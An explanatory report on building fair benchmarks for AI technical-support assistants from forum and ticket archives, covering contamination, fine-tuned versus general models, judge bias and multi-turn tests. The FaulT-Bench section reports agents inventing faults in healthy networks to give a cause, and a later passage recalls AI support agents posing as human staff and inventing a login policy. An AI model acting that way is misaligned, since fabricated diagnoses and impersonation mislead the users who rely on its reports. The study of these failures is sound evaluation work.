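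The tester can do less damage by logging every page the agent opens, searching the text for a distinctive phrase from the reference answer, and reading the matches to see whether they are copies of the thread. If they are, the agent can try the question again with those pages blocked. This is better than dropping the question, because threads that are easy to find probably concern common problems, and dropping them would tilt the test towards rare ones. The work grows with the number of pages, and a phrase search won't catch a page that paraphrases the reply. Sometimes the match is the current manual, which the maintainers may have updated because of the thread. In that case the agent has done what a good assistant should do, although the question no longer tests anything beyond the manual.

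### Fewer new threads, and doubts about who wrote them

Questions from after the cutoff are the simplest defence for a public archive, and Stack Overflow now produces very few of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports 969 new questions in September 2026. In March 2014, the busiest month, there were 207,169. By November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the number had already fallen to 109,120, so chatbots didn't start the decline, but most of the collapse came after them. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the totals by year:

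| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Both sources use Stack Exchange's public query tool, which leaves out deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably steeper. Monthly figures also change with the date of the query. PPC Land's figure for July was 1,442, but it had fallen to 1,175 in the count Cornelißen used in October.

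FreshStack began with 1,149 questions on five topics. Stack Overflow now receives fewer than that in a month across all programming languages and tools. Rebuilding the test for the newest models would therefore take little work, but it might yield almost no questions, especially for a specialised library. A project that runs its own forum or mailing list is more likely to have enough recent questions, provided its users still write to it.

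Experts are also withdrawing from Stack Overflow. A University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing disproportionately, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Stack Overflow reported that 64 percent of respondents to its 2026 survey visited less often for simple questions, and that developers were asking more advanced ones. If so, the remaining questions are harder and fewer experts are left to answer them.

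Some of the new replies may also come from a language model. Jeremy Stanley raised this on the mailing list of OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud services. Stanley, in *[all] Posting results from generative "AI" (LLM) queries*, complained of many recent, enthusiastic answers that looked as if someone had pasted the question into a tool like ChatGPT and passed off the result as personal experience. Some of these answers described a different open-source project with the same name. Stanley pointed out that people write to the list after trying everything else, probably including ChatGPT. He asked subscribers to name their sources but avoided setting a formal rule.

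Stanley's message is one person's complaint, so it doesn't show how common such replies are. But even a few could distort a test. If ChatGPT wrote the reference answer, a model from the same family is likely to match it, including its mistakes. The effect on scores is the same as with outdated references, except that it favors general models over those built from the archive.

If the user confirmed that a pasted reply worked, it is as good a reference as one a person wrote from scratch. The replies to worry about are the unconfirmed ones from people the maintainers don't know. Stack Overflow has also opened a trial version of a separate site where agents share and check solutions, so a tester who collects threads from the company's sites will have to record which site each reply came from.

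People wrote almost all replies from before November 2022, but every current model may have trained on them. Recent threads are less likely to be in the training data but more likely to contain text pasted from a language model. The safest choice is therefore recent threads in which a known maintainer replied and the user confirmed the fix, even if a project can find only a few dozen.

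## Do domain-tuned models beat general ones on these tests?

Domain-tuned models usually beat the small general models they started from. The margin is wide when answers are scored on text similarity, but small or uncertain when they are scored on correctness. Few studies compare tuned models with the strongest general models, and in a large comparison from October 2026 the tuned model clearly lost. Tuned models have done best where general models know very little about the software, or where the output has to follow a fixed format.

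### The house-style advantage

The people who answer a project's questions develop habits. A help desk may reply in two or three sentences, put the command first, link the same guide every time and end by asking the user to open a new ticket if the problem persists. A model fine-tuned on the archive learns these habits along with the fixes. If the same people wrote the reference answers, the tuned model gets credit for matching their habits that a general model recommending the same fix in its own words does not.

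Some of what a model learns this way is useful. Users often prefer short replies, and a general model wouldn't have learned the name of the right queue. But a single score can't separate the useful part from the rest, and a model can learn the style of the answers without the knowledge in them, as the tuned ChatGPT did in Pivarski's HEP-Help trial.

### Five systems on 400 Purdue tickets

Barezi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, on the rewritten tickets. They tested five systems on the 400 held-out questions: the tuned model, the original model, one system that retrieves passages from old tickets, one that retrieves passages from the user guides, and one that merges the tuned model's answer with the answer based on the guides. Two judge models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, graded each answer's correctness from 1 to 5, given the reference answer but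 not the name of the system that wrote it.

| System | Average length in words | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 | Correctness, Qwen | Correctness, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 255 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 3.34 | 2.40 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 3.21 | 3.19 |
| Retrieval from tickets | 184 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 3.15 | 2.58 |
| Retrieval from user guides | 154 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.18 | 2.38 |
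| Combined system | 112 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 3.00 | 2.32 |

The tuned model beat the original on both text scores, with answers less than a third as long. Embedding similarity rose only from 0.70 to 0.74. Barezi and colleagues accept that part of the lead comes from training the model to write the kind of text they scored it against.

A tester could estimate how large that part is by scoring each model's answers against the references for other questions, as in Krishnappa and colleagues' shuffling test. Whatever similarity remains must come from style and vocabulary, so

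gain from content = (tuned real − tuned shuffled) − (original real − original shuffled)

At Purdue, the tuned model's real ROUGE-1 score was 0.44 and the general model's was 0.28, a gain of 0.16. If their shuffled scores were 0.36 and 0.24, the real scores would be higher by 0.08 and 0.04. The gain from content would then be the difference, 0.04, and the other 0.12 would come from house style. These shuffled scores are invented, but producing real ones would take only minutes.

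The judges disagreed about correctness. Gemma rated the tuned model 0.79 points above the original, while Qwen rated it 0.13 points below. Both differences are larger than chance would explain on 400 questions. Averaging the two judges' scores gives the tuned model a seemingly solid lead, 3.20 to 2.87, that matches neither judge's ratings.

The two judges gave the tuned model almost the same grade, but Gemma graded the other four systems 0.57 to 0.94 points lower than Qwen did. One possible reason is that Gemma wrote much of the test. The team chose judges from model families that had produced none of the graded answers, but the same Gemma model had extracted the questions and solutions from the tickets and rewritten the staff's replies. It therefore wrote both the references and the 11,244 pairs that the tuned model learned from. A judge that favors text like its own would favor the tuned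 model most. The system with the next-smallest gap between the judges retrieves old tickets and also reads text that Gemma wrote.

A more innocent explanation is that Gemma may have graded every answer more strictly against the reference, which would produce the same pattern. A judge from a third model family, or references rewritten by a different model, would help decide between the two explanations.

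The judges also graded completeness, and retrieval from tickets scored highest, with 3.11 against 2.85 for the tuned model. Across all 2,000 answers, length correlated with completeness (0.37) but hardly at all with correctness (−0.04), although the prompt told the judges not to reward length. The long answers contained more steps, including more that didn't apply. Retrieval still has a practical advantage that the test couldn't measure, because the center can add last week's tickets to the index without retraining the model.

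### Why the manuals scored low and the merger failed

The system that answers from the user guides had the lowest BERTScore of the five, 0.02, partly because many of the references describe account or storage changes that the guides don't cover. It declined to answer 19 of the 400 questions because it lacked relevant passages. Declining is right for an assistant that shouldn't guess, but it gets no credit when compared with a staff reply. The judges rated the system more favorably than the text scores did, and Qwen's ratings showed no real difference in correctness between it and the tuned model.

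The tuned model and the guides also had different strengths. On the judges' average grade, the tuned model was better by at least one point on 144 questions, and the guides were better by at least one point on 44. The two were less than a point apart on the remaining 212. A system that always chose the better answer would have scored 3.41 for correctness, compared with 3.20 for the tuned model alone. The 3.41 is somewhat too high because the team chose the winners with the same grades it then averaged. When two answers are equally good, random errors in the judges' grades can put one ahead, and choosing that one raises the average.

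The combined system scored 2.66, below both of its sources. Its instructions were to prefer the guides, which are official and current, whenever the two answers disagreed on a concrete fact such as a command or a path. This pulled 78 percent of the merged answers closer to the guides, which were right less often on these questions. Rewriting two answers into one also lowered scores. On the 212 questions where the sources were about equal, averaging 2.83 and 2.88, the merged answers averaged 2.64.

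Barezi and colleagues then tried two methods of choosing one of the two answers and returning it unchanged, but neither beat the tuned model alone. A simple statistical model, which used the words in the question and signs such as a refusal to answer, chose the answer from the guides for 6 percent of questions and scored 3.19. A language model asked to pick the better answer scored 3.08. When shown each pair in both orders, it picked the same answer both times for only 51 percent of questions, so its choice often depended on which answer came first.

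The team tested no frontier models (the strongest models from the leading companies) because the center's rules keep ticket text on the university's machines. The team notes that the public guides would allow such a comparison for the system that uses them. However, the 400 questions also come from tickets, so staff would have to write new ones. The university does host a stronger general model, Qwen2.5-72B, which has nine times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) as the model the team tuned, but the team used it only as a judge. Having it answer the questions, with the guides and old tickets to search, would have shown whether tuning a small model was worth the effort.

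### BioStarsGPT, a model trained on forum threads

A similar pattern appears in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Muneeb and Ascher (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature*, built a model called BioStarsGPT from BioStars, a forum where researchers ask about software and methods. They collected 90,734 questions from 15 years and kept 45,367, each with at least one reply but not necessarily an accepted answer.

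Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each thread and wrote new question-and-answer pairs from it, some about the biological background and some about tools and settings. After filtering, 154,282 pairs remained, more than three per thread. Because Gemini wrote both the questions and the reference answers, the model being tested never receives a user's original first message, with its missing details and wrong terms.

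The team set aside 100 pairs for testing and fine-tuned several small models on most of the rest. Qwen2.5-7B did best. The table compares its scores with the highest score any untuned model reached on each measure.

| Measure | Best untuned model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.76 | 0.77 |

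Muneeb and Ascher report gains of "6%" for BLEU and "18%" for ROUGE-1, but these are absolute differences on a scale from 0 to 1, and the BLEU score more than doubled. The ROUGE-1 scores are almost the same as Purdue's, and embedding similarity again hardly changed. In both projects, tuning changed the model's wording far more than what its answers were about.

These measures depend heavily on the format of the answers. When Gemini 2.5 answered the questions without the threads, its ROUGE-1 was 0.08, the lowest of the five untuned models, even though a version of Gemini had written the reference answers. It also came last in a companion test, where Muneeb and Ascher think its answers were too detailed. Much smaller models scored higher than Gemini, so the scores are probably not a good measure of knowledge.

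The team had BioStarsGPT answer 142 questions on four topics and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to review the answers. Gemini judged 84 (59 percent) conceptually sound but in need of technical refinement, and the other 58 incorrect or irrelevant. No person graded these answers, and no untuned model answered the same questions, so the 59 percent doesn't show whether the tuning helped.

People checked the tuned model's answers to 15 questions chosen at random from the forum. Six answers were accurate, seven were partly correct, one was wrong, and one couldn't be verified. With so few questions, the true share of accurate answers could be anywhere from about 20 to 64 percent. Muneeb and Ascher blame some of the weak answers on the archive, where many replies are brief or incomplete, and the model learned to be brief too. The answers became more complete and more accurate when Gemini expanded them, which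 suggests that the general model contained more relevant knowledge than the tuned one.

### PRSGPT's near-perfect score

The same paper describes a sister model, PRSGPT, which answers questions about 32 programs for calculating polygenic risk scores, estimates of a person's inherited risk of a disease. Gemini again wrote the training pairs, this time from the programs' manuals, code and websites instead of a forum. On 100 test questions, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B had a ROUGE-1 of 0.94, against 0.24 for the best untuned model, and reproduced 41 percent of the reference answers word for word.

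A model might match a very short answer, such as the name of a license, by chance, but it is very unlikely to match a whole paragraph word for word. LLaMA-3.2-3B, tuned on the same pairs, matched no answers exactly. Qwen had probably seen many of the test answers in training, either because some test pairs were also in the training set or because Gemini had given the same answer to several questions. The team removed nearly identical questions, but it then drew the test from every group of similar questions, so questions similar to the test questions stayed in the training data.

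The length of the training fits this explanation. Qwen made 37 passes over PRSGPT's 23,278 training pairs, but time allowed only four over the much larger BioStars set. At Purdue, the tuned model's predictions on tickets it hadn't trained on started getting worse during the third pass, while those on its training tickets kept improving. The team took this as the start of memorisation, so they went back to the version from the end of the second pass. Muneeb and Ascher don't discuss why PRSGPT scored so high. Their dataset is public, so anyone could search it for the 41 answers.

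A second test of PRSGPT used facts from outside its training pairs. Muneeb and Ascher turned a published table comparing polygenic risk programs into 176 questions on 11 properties of 16 programs. PRSGPT answered 109 correctly (61.9 percent), Gemini 108 and Claude 126 (71.6 percent). Matching Gemini is impressive for a small model, and the team also found PRSGPT's answers more detailed. But PRSGPT would have beaten both general models easily if the 0.94 had been a good measure of its grasp of the subject.

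### Tuning and retrieval together

A project can both tune a model and give it documents. Barezi and colleagues describe a study by Zheng and colleagues (2026) that used roughly 60,000 tickets from the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), which runs supercomputers for researchers. The study compared eight combinations of fine-tuning on old tickets, retrieval from documents, and worked examples in the prompt, and scored the answers for accuracy and coherence. Barezi and colleagues don't say which combination did best.

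Turning each of the three methods on or off gives eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2), and testing them all shows whether the methods teach a model the same things. If tuning adds 15 points without documents but only 3 with them, the model has mostly learned what it could have looked up. If tuning still adds 15 points with documents, the model has learned something the documents lack, or a style that the scoring rewards.

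*Open-Source LLMs for Technical Q&A* (2025) tested fewer combinations. It started with 73,560 Stack Exchange posts from 2014 to 2023, kept those with accepted answers, and compared six open models, all released before 2025, in three setups: as released, with retrieval, and with retrieval plus fine-tuning. Retrieval improved all six, and fine-tuning improved them further. Solar-10.7B did best and, according to the study, came close to expert answers. The study didn't test fine-tuning without retrieval, so it can't show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

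The scores measured fluency and similarity to the accepted answers, so "close to expert" means the answers read like the experts'. Accepted answers on Stack Exchange share many conventions even though thousands of people wrote them, so a model tuned on them has the house-style advantage here too. The study, a self-described vision paper, recommends these models as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4 and Claude 3, but its comparison included only six open models.

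*HPC-LLM* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) also combines tuning with retrieval, for questions about using supercomputers. Shahin and Alsmadi trained their model on public documentation and machine-written examples. With retrieval, it performed about as well as an untuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters while using about a third of the memory. Its BERTScore of 0.808 is probably raw, while Purdue's 0.27 is rescaled, so the two shouldn't be compared.

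### Small tuned models against frontier models

The most informative comparison with frontier models comes from physics and doesn't use an archive. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory and NVIDIA tested models on 250 expert-written questions and answers about inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a fuel capsule until it ignites. They built their tuned model, Prospero, by training an open NVIDIA model with 49 billion parameters on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on about a million questions with answers, of which 180,253 were about fusion.

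Three language models graded all the answers blind, using a detailed rubric. The table gives the scores out of 100. The scores for Prospero and its base model are calculated from the paper's results for each type of question.

| Model | On its own | With a search of the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.2 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 to 64.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 to 49.4 |
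| Prospero | about 40 | not reported |
| Prospero's base model | about 30 | not reported |

Tuning raised Prospero's score by 10.7 points, but it still trailed Claude by nearly 30. Retrieval raised Gemma 4's score by about 14 points without any training. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because the starting models differ, but retrieval takes far fewer resources. Retrieval made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's score, apparently because the model's training already covered most of the useful material in the literature. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three judges, but all three ranked Claude first, so a judge's preference for its own model family can't explain Claude's lead.

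Prospero scored higher on 169 of the 250 questions and lower on 53. It gained about 19 points on questions that require an explanation but only 4 on numerical ones. We would expect this if tuning mostly taught the model how specialists write about fusion. But explanations also depend more on having read the literature, so the model may have learned real physics as well. Radha and colleagues recommend testing what existing models know, and whether retrieval helps them, before doing extensive extra training.

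Fusion has a large public literature, so the result may not carry over to a library that few people use. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ChatHPC* (2025) offers the best evidence for tuning a model for such a library. The laboratory tuned a model called ChatIRIS for IRIS, a system that lets one program run on several kinds of processor. ChatIRIS scored 95 percent on questions about the documentation, compared with 70 percent for the ChatGPT of the time and 0 percent for Code Llama, an older open model. The gap was wider for translating existing programs into IRIS code. On programs written in HIP, a programming system for graphics processors, ChatIRIS scored 81.6 percent and ChatGPT 10 percent, although the training examples contained no HIP.

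ChatIRIS must therefore have learned something about IRIS, beyond house style, that it could apply to new material. It is still unknown whether a current frontier model given the IRIS manual would do as well, which matters to a project deciding today whether to tune its own model. A coding agent that can also compile its attempts and fix the errors would be even harder to beat.

A tuned model can also win because it follows the required format more closely. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) tested models on sorting documents into a fixed list of 51 subcategories. Frontier models trailed the tuned local model by 15 to 20 percentage points, but by only 7.4 on documents from real use. Tuning raised the share of correct main categories by 8.7 points and adherence to the list of subcategories by 29.2. GPT-5 invented subcategory names. A program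 that reads the labels would fail on an invented one, so keeping to the list matters in this task. Format matters less in support answers, where few users care whether a reply follows the project's usual layout.

### What a fair comparison needs

A project should compare its tuned model with the base model, to see what the tuning did, and with the best general model it could use instead, to decide whether to deploy the tuned one. Most published studies include only the first comparison.

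Every model in the test needs the same documents. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that a model with 4 billion parameters, given a reference text, was about as correct as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on a test of factual knowledge. A tuned model with the project's manual may look as strong as a frontier model without it, regardless of how much the tuning helped. For Purdue, a fair test would give the general model the guides and old tickets too.

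A model may not use the documents it is given. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered scientific questions mostly from memory when the retrieved passages were noisy, and scored higher on the official leaderboard than a system that kept closely to its sources. Memory may be good enough for general science, but a model can't have learned in training about a queue that a university opened last month. A test should include some questions that can be answered only from the project's documents, and report the scores on those questions separately.

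The models should also get the same instructions, and these should describe a good answer. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), which tunes small models to ask users clarifying questions, sent seven untuned models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, identical messages with the task rules and the output patterns to follow. For support answers, the message could include the length limit and sample replies that help separate style from content in text-similarity scores. Khan and colleagues cite a study by Molavi and colleagues in which examples of previously accepted answers brought a model's answers closer to what each user wanted. A word limit would have made the Purdue comparison fairer, because the original model wrote 255 words on average and the tuned one 76.

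Even then, graders may recognize the house style. To reduce this risk, a separate model can turn every answer, including the archived reply, into a plain list of the steps and commands it recommends, and graders can be shown only the lists. The tester has to compare about 20 lists with the full answers to check whether the rewriting corrected a mistake or dropped a warning. Grading against a checklist of required points also helps.

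Human graders who work for the project may also prefer answers that sound like their own. At Purdue, support staff are now rating a sample of answers blind, including the staff's own replies, for correctness, completeness and whether they would send the answer to the user. This will be the first check of the two judges against people. The last question invites this preference, so the correctness ratings will be better evidence of what the tuned model knows. An experienced user from another university could grade part of the sample, since someone who has never worked at the support desk wouldn't recognize its habits.

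Tuning can also make a model worse at things the archive doesn't cover, and a test made only of archived questions won't reveal it. While Radha and colleagues were training Prospero on fusion papers, its accuracy on a general science test fell, mainly because it left more questions unanswered, and recovered only after further training on broader material. Strich, Schneider and colleagues tuned an older model on the code of a single project, the Spyder programming environment, and ran two standard coding tests to see whether it had lost general skills (*On Improving Repository-Level Code QA for Large Language Models*, 2024). A help desk could check for the same loss with a few dozen ordinary questions about Python or the Linux command line.

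## What does one question with one answer miss about technical support?

Most tests built from an archive give a model one question and score one answer, but Smith and colleagues write that an exchange with a PETSc user rarely ends there. The user's first message may be vague or use the wrong terms, so a developer asks for details. Other developers join in, the user's questions become more precise, and people try out code along the way. The team compares this to a treasure hunt in which clues turn up gradually, and warns that users and developers both give wrong information by mistake.

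A tester who keeps only fujisan's first message and Jolivet's first reply loses the correction to fujisan's code and the message five days later that confirmed which setting had worked. Shortening Sam's ticket in the same way removes the staff member's question that led to the cause.

One-answer tests also can't show whether a model recovers from a mistake. Lugato and colleagues report that the assistant for CMS computing operators once suggested a command that the installed software rejected, then gave one that worked after the operator pasted back the error message. A one-answer test would have scored only the first reply and recorded a failure.

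Not all support requires a long exchange, though. Between February and April 2026, the CMS assistant received 598 messages in 393 conversations, so at least 188 conversations, nearly half, had only one message from the user. Some of those users got what they needed, and others may have given up.

### When the right reply is another question

Suppose a memory limit causes half of all failures like Sam's, where a script stops and prints only "Killed". A model that always gives memory as the cause will be right half the time. A model that asks where the script runs will usually be able to identify the cause from Sam's reply, but a one-answer test gives it no points.

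A fairer test lets the model ask, but charges for it. Say a correct final answer earns 1 point, each question costs c, and wrong advice costs h. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, and the user's reply would settle the matter, asking pays off when

1 − c > p − h × (1 − p)

With c = 0.1 and h = 0, asking about Sam's script scores 0.9 and guessing scores 0.5. If the first message had left little doubt, with p = 0.95, guessing would score 0.95, so the model should answer at once. The penalty c therefore discourages a model from questioning every user. If wrong advice could destroy the user's data, the tester might set h to 2. The same guess then scores 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.85, and asking is better again. The choice of c and h can change a ranking, so the tester should set both before seeing any results.

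Someone also has to answer the model's questions. The tester can list the facts that Sam reported during the thread and have another language model play Sam and reveal each fact only when the tested model asks for it. But a thread contains only the facts that staff asked about. The tested model might sensibly ask which version of Python Sam uses, and the simulated Sam would have no answer. A maintainer can add plausible answers to the most likely questions.

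A project that can't run whole conversations can grade the clarifying questions a model asks. "Where are you running the script?" deserves credit because the reply would change the advice, while "Can you give more details?" does not. The test also needs some user questions that already contain all the necessary information, so that a model loses points for asking for more.

### CodeAssistBench

*CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a test of whole conversations built from GitHub issues labeled as questions or requests for help. A language model screened the threads, checking among other things whether someone other than the asker had solved the problem and whether the asker had confirmed the solution. The 3,286 issues that remained, out of 25,656, came from 214 projects in seven programming languages.

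In the test, one language model plays the user, posting the original question and following up on the replies. The model under test plays the maintainer and can explore the project's code. A third model judges the conversation once the simulated user is satisfied or after ten rounds.

The user and the judge both work from a list of conditions for a satisfactory answer, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracted from the original thread. Each condition describes what the user needs and leaves the method open. In the instructions to Claude, "Use numpy.where(...)" is an example of a condition that is too specific, "A working solution" is too general, and "Vectorized conditional selection" is about right.

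In one issue, a user wanted to change the ports of an application and its proxy to avoid clashes with other programs. GPT-4.1 mini met all three conditions by explaining how to change the application's port, pointing out that the proxy's port didn't need exposing, and supplying a configuration file without conflicts. Claude Haiku 3.5 failed because it gave no clear guidance about the proxy.

Some answers are only correct if they work in practice. For these issues, the team's software built a container, an isolated copy of the project with everything it needs to run, from the version closest to the date of the question. If the solution fails there, the judge has to mark the answer incorrect, however good the explanation. The software built containers for 238 of the 294 issues that needed them, and the team dropped the rest. Only 7 percent of the final questions have a container, so the judge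 assesses most answers without running anything.

Kim and colleagues tested six models on 194 questions from projects created after November 2024 and 350 from a set of GitHub's most popular projects of any age. GPT-4.1 mini did best on both, with 16 and 29 percent of its conversations fully correct. Later studies used other selections of the questions:

| Study | Questions | Model | Fully correct |
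|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, recent projects | 194 | GPT-4.1 mini | 16% |
| Kim and colleagues, popular projects | 350 | GPT-4.1 mini | 29% |
| Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT* | 135 | GPT-5 | 53% |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReConMem* | 268 | Qwen3-235B | 19–28% |

The studies differ in their questions and in the tools they gave the models, so the rise from 16 to 53 percent isn't a clean measure of progress. The models in all four rows are also from 2025, and today's strongest would probably do better.

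The range in the last row comes from how the assistant kept track of the conversation, which a one-answer test can't measure. Qwen scored 23.5 percent when given the full conversation history and 27.6 percent with a system that stores short notes and links them to the relevant code. The difference is 11 questions, so luck may explain part of it. Qwen could read the code in this study but not run it.

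The original scores also have a wide margin of error. Two software engineers who graded 310 of the answers agreed with each other 78 percent of the time, and the judge agreed with them 66 percent of the time. Reviewers found 86 percent of the extracted conditions accurate. A fully correct answer has to meet all its conditions, so if a question has three and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are accurate is 0.863³, or 64 percent. About a third of such questions would contain an inaccurate condition that could cause a good answer to fail. Reviewers rated only 66 percent of the conditions complete, so an answer can also pass without covering everything the user needed.

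The simulated user also knows more than a real one, because it can check each reply against the conditions and keep asking until the model supplies what is missing. Fujisan had no list of conditions and could only try the advice. Asking again probably helps some conversations succeed, but many long ones still failed. On the recent projects, GPT-4.1 mini's correct conversations averaged about three rounds and its incorrect ones almost six.

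Kim and colleagues attribute the low scores on recent projects mainly to software changes that came after the models' training. As evidence, they had a model generate 50 artificial projects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 74 percent of the questions about these projects correctly, compared with 11 percent for recent real projects. But the artificial projects also had better documentation, which could explain much of the difference.

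### Tickets that report the wrong fault

Archives contain plenty of mistaken questions, but filters that keep only solved threads remove many of the cases where nothing was wrong. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle mistaken reports. They wrote 200 trouble tickets for eight computer networks emulated with real routing software. Of these, 80 accurately describe a real fault. The other 120 are misleading: 24 name the wrong device, 24 give the wrong cause, and 72 report a fault in a healthy network.

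Tseng and colleagues tested three agents that could inspect the network with the same 22 tools. Claude Code and SADE both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but SADE also had troubleshooting playbooks and helper scripts. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, ran on GPT-5. A judge model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 1. Finding the right fault, or correctly finding none, counted for 70 percent of the score, and the explanation counted for 30 percent. The researchers also rewrote the 72 false reports in other styles. The table averages the three agents' scores.

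| Ticket | Score | Invented a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.93 | |
| Blames the wrong device | 0.96 | |
| Gives the wrong cause | 0.91 | |
| False report, technical wording | 0.82 | 17% |
| False report, confident layperson who names a cause | 0.82 | 16% |
| False report, unsure layperson who names no cause | 0.68 | 31% |
| Confident layperson's report with the certainty removed | 0.64 | 35% |
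| The same, with device names and addresses removed | 0.50 | 47% |

A ticket that blamed the wrong device or cause hardly affected the agents' diagnoses, because a real fault leaves traces they can find anyway. On healthy networks, the agents often disproved the reported symptom and then kept looking until they found something harmless to present as the cause. SADE invented a fault in 24 percent of the runs it completed, ReAct in 16 percent and Claude Code in 11 percent. SADE also scored highest for reasoning on these tickets, so a careful investigation didn't prevent the wrong conclusion. Its playbooks, which should help it find real faults, may have given it more things to suspect.

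The percentages leave out runs in which an agent used all 20 turns without answering, as Claude Code did most often. If those runs count as failures, the rates are 26 percent for SADE, 19 for ReAct and 18 for Claude Code, and Claude Code's lead over ReAct almost disappears. On the tickets without names or addresses, Claude Code gave no answer in 49 percent of runs and invented a fault in 74 percent of the rest. It reached the right conclusion about 13 percent of the time, against roughly 61 percent for SADE. The agent that did best on technically worded false reports did worst on vague ones, so a help desk that tested agents only on precisely worded tickets could choose the wrong one.

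Tseng and colleagues conclude that agents depend on how much of a ticket they can check, rather than on how sure the writer sounds. Removing the names and addresses lowered the score by 14 points, but removing the confident layperson's certainty while leaving the addresses in lowered it by 18. One explanation is that an agent can test and reject a definite claim, such as "this port is failing". Most of the 18-point drop came from Claude Code, so the effect may be smaller for other agents.

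The agents had no user to question, but a technician would answer the vaguest tickets by asking which office the person was in. Some of the false reports describe intermittent trouble, such as a gateway that drops out for a few seconds at random. The testers know that the gateway is fine, but on a real network a few successful checks wouldn't prove it. The best reply might be to say that everything looks normal now and ask the user to note the time of the next dropout.

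A project can add this kind of question from the archived threads its filters rejected. Tickets that staff closed because the system was working as intended make good test items, and the reference answer is that nothing needs fixing.

### Assistants that run the software

An assistant that can run the software can check its advice before giving it. Smith and colleagues' PETSc system detects code in an answer and can pass it to a compiler. Compiling would catch a call to a function that doesn't exist, but not a bad choice of solver, because users can select the solver with an option when the program starts. The assistant has to run the program to find out that GMRES fails on fujisan's matrix.

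*An AI Assistant for CMS Combine* (Galli, 2026) describes an assistant that does this. The CMS experiment uses Combine to produce most of its statistical results, and the program's many methods, options and error messages lead to repeated support questions. The assistant answers from the tool's own trusted sources and cites them. It can also run a user's command in an isolated sandbox, where mistakes do no damage, to reproduce an error or check a result. Galli presented the design in a September 2026 talk, and the abstract gives no test scores.

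Execution also changes what a reference answer is for. When a grader compares texts, the model's answer has to agree with the reference. When a tester can run the answer, the reference helps the tester decide what a successful run looks like. Fujisan wanted the x that brings Ax as close to b as possible, and any such x satisfies

Aᵀ(b − Ax) = 0

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. A script can run a model's suggested settings on fujisan's matrix and test whether the left side is close to zero. LSQR can pass, and so can CGLS or a method that no maintainer thought of, without anyone listing the accepted answers in advance. The tester can run Jolivet's advice through the same script first. If it no longer works in the current version of PETSc, the tester learns that the reference is out of date before scoring any model.

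A successful run isn't always a good answer. An agent could make Sam's script finish by cutting the input file from 30 GB back to 2 GB, so the test has to check the output as well as the error message. Settings that work for 33 equations may also be far too slow for 33 million. Jolivet explained which choices would work on larger problems, and a grader still needs his reply to judge that part of an answer.

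The sandbox has to match what users have. If the CMS assistant had tested its rejected command in a sandbox with the newest release, the command would have worked there and still failed for the operator. During testing, the sandbox also needs to be cut off from the internet. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of coding assistants over long conversations, warns that a strong model with only a command line can find newer versions of a project online, which may contain the fix.

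Running FaulT-Bench's three agents once over the 200 scenarios took about 59 hours on a single workstation and cost about $165, since each run needed a freshly started network.

### What happens after the answer

A project that deploys an assistant can measure whether it solves people's problems. The most direct measure is the share of tickets that users confirm as solved. Closed tickets are easier to count, but a ticket may close because the user gave up, so the project should also count those that users reopen within a few weeks. If people keep asking about something the assistant has already explained to them, the explanation probably isn't working. A fall in repeat questions is harder to interpret, because users may have gone elsewhere.

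Harm from wrong advice is rare enough that an ordinary test can miss it. If a test of 400 questions turns up no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent (3/400, the upper end of a 95 percent interval). At that rate, a service with 1,000 questions a month would give seven or eight harmful answers, and even one can do serious damage. Smith and colleagues recall a company whose AI support agents, posing as human staff, invented a login policy, after which many customers canceled their accounts. Partly for this reason, the PETSc team had avoided fully automated support when it described its system in 2025.

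The CMS assistant's 20 users cast 99 votes, 70 percent of them positive. The most common complaint was that the assistant lacked a capability, usually access to live data. A test made of old questions to human staff could easily miss this problem, because the staff had such access.

These studies give only indirect evidence of how well benchmark scores predict such outcomes. Kim and colleagues report that models scoring 70 to 83 percent on questions in the style of Stack Overflow solved only 7 to 16 percent of the issues from recent projects. A good score on short, general questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can help with a particular project, even before real users are involved. Lugato and colleagues have both expert grades and live feedback, but they report one feedback rate for the whole service, so readers can't compare it with the grades of the separate systems.

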